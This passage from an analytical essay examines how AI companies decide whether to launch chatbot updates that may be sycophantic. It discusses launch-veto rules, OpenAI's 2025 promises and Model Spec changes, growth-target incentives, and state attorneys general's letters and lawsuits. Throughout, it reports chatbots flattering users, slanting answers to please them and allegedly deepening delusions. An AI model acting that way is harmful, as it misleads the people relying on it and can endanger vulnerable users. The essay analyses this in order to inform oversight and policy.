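If a sycophantic release does as much harm as delaying a good update by 20 weeks (H = 20), the losses are 6.4, 4.1 and 1.7. The targeted test has the lowest loss whenever H is between about 3.5 and 96. Below that range, the company may as well launch and fix any problems later. Above it, a veto has a lower loss, which is a good reason to use one when a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

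However, the third rule needs a good test. If the testers can't explain what bothers them, the company may test for the wrong thing. A test no better than a coin toss would have an expected loss of 5.6 when H is 20, which is worse than a veto. The company should therefore give testers who can't explain their concern more time with the model before it writes the test.

The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the test result is still unclear at the deadline. Launching by default gives people who want the update a reason to work slowly on the test, and holding it back by default gives objectors a reason to do the same. One solution is to name a person who will decide and require them to write down their reasons.

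Testers will also miss some sycophantic versions. With the same figures, about 5% of the A/B winners that nobody objects to would be badly sycophantic. The company should therefore run its standard sycophancy test on every update and save the targeted tests for disputes.

### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as launch-blocking, meaning that any of them could stop a release until someone resolved it. The company said it would act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It didn't say who could raise an objection, how many testers had to agree, or who would settle the matter, so the promise allows managers to stop a launch but doesn't give testers a veto.

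The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna is a useful test of the first part of this promise. OpenAI had named hallucination as a reason to block a launch, but it released the update despite the rise in factual errors. The company may have set a limit that the update met, so the release doesn't prove that it broke its promise. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the rule unless it publishes the limit.

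It is even harder to check whether OpenAI has blocked a launch because of testers' impressions, since users would never have received the update and may never have heard of it. OpenAI could publish each year how many updates its testers objected to, how many of those it delayed, how many it launched anyway, and how often the testers turned out to be right. This would reveal little of value to competitors.

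OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would try a model and give direct feedback before launch. It promised this only "in some cases", so a single unannounced, invitation-only trial would be enough to keep the promise. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners is not clear evidence of an alpha phase, because the US government requested it.

An alpha phase could well have helped in April 2025, because volunteers with a shared forum could have compared screenshots before the launch, as the public did afterwards. A single convincing example of a fault is useful no matter who finds it, even though volunteers' ratings are a poor guide to what most users think.

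OpenAI's record on disclosure is better. It promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates, and it published Luna's unfavourable error figures on the day of release. But its release note did not compare levels of flattery.

OpenAI has also made visible progress on testing whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests for this in March 2026, nearly 11 months after the promise. Outsiders can run similar tests because the Spec is public. *SpecEval* (2025), which studies whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April 2025 update as an example of a model not following them. Such tests can show how a released model behaves, but not whether anyone at the company objected to releasing it.

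### What the new Model Spec adds

A tester who can cite a written rule has a stronger case for stopping a launch than one who says a model feels off. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

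OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained defaults of different strengths. Users could override the weakest ones, called guidelines, without saying so. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Users had to override stronger defaults explicitly.

Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not slant an answer just to please the user.

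In one of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer explains what supporters and critics of the decision think, while the bad one adopts a Democratic slant without telling the user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the user never hinted at wanting biased coverage. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

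He is right that this example is easy. The bookkeeper who wants to quit her job and open a pottery studio is a harder case, and another passage Mowshowitz quotes is more useful for it. That passage warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and tells the model to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked. But the model must not treat its guess about what users will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A chatbot that followed this advice would ask the bookkeeper how long her savings would last, then draft her resignation letter if she still wanted it.

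Other changes could make flattery harder to control. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules so that the model could adapt to each person's preferences, and added guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand them. In 2025, the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The model now has to consider the bookkeeper's liking for encouragement when it chooses its tone, but not when it judges her business plan. Testers could check this by submitting the same plan with and without the stored memory and comparing the risks listed in each answer.

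OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a launch doesn't automatically stop when a model breaks one of its rules. A tester can still use the Spec to explain an objection.

### When growth teams read growth metrics

The manager who decides whether to release an update may also have a growth target. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT reportedly set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If an A/B test shows that a new version brings people back more often, that is good news for a manager with such a goal, both about the product and about her own performance. If testers object because of a harm they can't measure, she has to give up a measurable gain to act on their concern.

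She may sincerely believe that the testers are being fussy. People tend to question evidence less when they like its conclusion. The timing also favours a launch, because the extra visits count towards this quarter's target, while any harm may appear months later and not be counted against any target.

The company could give the launch decision to someone without a growth target. However, a reviewer who is blamed for bad launches but gets no credit for good ones will block too many updates. The company should hold that person accountable for blocking or delaying good updates as well as for approving bad ones.

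Developers can reasonably answer worries about incentives by arguing that flattery is bad for business. People who discover that a chatbot praises everyone will stop trusting it and leave. If this is right, a growth team that looks far enough ahead will want to stop the flattery.

Raúl Labrador, Idaho's attorney general, alleges nearly the opposite. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, he claims that OpenAI misled people into trusting ChatGPT, and that their trust and dependence increased its users, engagement and revenue. Trust is valuable to the company in both arguments, but they differ on whether a company has to deserve it.

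The experiments described earlier favour Labrador's view in the short term, because people trusted the sycophantic chatbots more. But those participants hadn't discovered that the chatbots were flattering them, and the developers' argument is about people who do discover it.

A company could test this the next time it reduces flattery. It would keep a random group of users on the old version for six months and compare how many people in each group stayed. Halfway through, it would show half of each group how the two versions answer the same questions. If 60% of users normally stay for six months, the company would need about 9,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference. To measure the effect of this disclosure separately, it would need that many in each of the four resulting groups.

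The Luna update was an opportunity for such a test. Tom's Guide reports that paying subscribers kept a more talkative main model. Subscribers aren't a random comparison group, but OpenAI could have kept a random group of free users on the earlier version. It would also have needed an update that changed only the flattery, not the length of the answers.

If users left a flattering model sooner, the growth team could catch the problem just by running longer tests. But if they stayed, growth would conflict with their interests, and the company would have a stronger reason to let someone outside the growth team decide whether to launch.

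### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general, who can sue companies for deceiving consumers, have begun pressing AI companies on these decisions. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). The recipients included OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* also lists Anthropic and Apple.

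The attorneys general cited at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Inside Investigator reports that they asked the companies to:

- write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs
- test for safety and warn users
- plan how to recall harmful models
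- put safety ahead of profit
- allow outside audits.

A recall plan would largely be a plan for rolling back an update. The request for audits is the most relevant to who can stop a launch, because an auditor could read the testers' objections and see how managers answered them. A promise to put safety ahead of profit is much harder to verify, since almost any company would claim to do so already. A company could make that promise more concrete by not letting anyone with a growth target make the final launch decision.

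### Duties under state law

The attorneys general argued that existing legal duties apply, although their letter created no new ones. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of their position, state laws require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products, and sycophantic outputs may count as "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate people. The attorneys general said companies must comply when they design a product and, through continued monitoring, after they release it. By that reasoning, the duties would apply to an update as well as to the original model.

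Under these general duties, a company could face a claim that it failed to warn users about a sycophantic update, but a duty to warn doesn't specify which test developers should run before a launch or how bad a score has to be to stop it. The attorneys general were also stating their own view of the law, and a court may disagree.

According to ConsumerAffairs, Utah and New York had by then gone further and enacted their own rules for chatbots, while President Trump was planning an order to bar states from regulating AI.

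### The lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. It makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach complained that AI companies "are asked to police themselves" (McLaughlin, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, 2026).

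Arizona's case deals most directly with sycophancy. Attorney general Kris Mayes alleges in the complaint that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. She claims this design keeps people, including children, on the service for as long as possible, and that OpenAI broke the state's Consumer Fraud Act.

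OpenAI's spokesman, Eric Porterfield, told The Epoch Times that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. He pointed to parental controls and break reminders. These are relevant to the claims about children, but the statement McLaughlin quotes doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI hid how agreeable ChatGPT was. The company had said in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent. Its internal targets and launch records would be much better evidence of whether this was true than either side's public statements.

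The eight states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, particularly for young users. They also seek penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young people who were harmed. Geo News reported on 15 October that the allegations had not been proven in court.

In early November 2025, private plaintiffs also filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. They alleged negligence and wrongful death, among other claims, and argued that the company had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. They want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The following month, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the delusions that led her son to kill her and himself. ConsumerAffairs reports that OpenAI expressed sorrow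 and said it was working on safety improvements.

Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, adds that an association between long conversations and a death does not establish that the chatbot caused the death. Neither Digital Trends nor Geo News mentions a ruling that GPT-4o caused any of these harms.

Lawsuits could give companies a reason to take testers' objections seriously. If a tester warns in writing that a model is sycophantic and the company launches it anyway, the warning could become evidence that the company knew of the risk. But a cautious lawyer might then tell staff to stop putting such warnings in writing. That would undermine a rule that objections trigger tests, because the company needs clear written objections to decide what to test and to track how often its testers are right.
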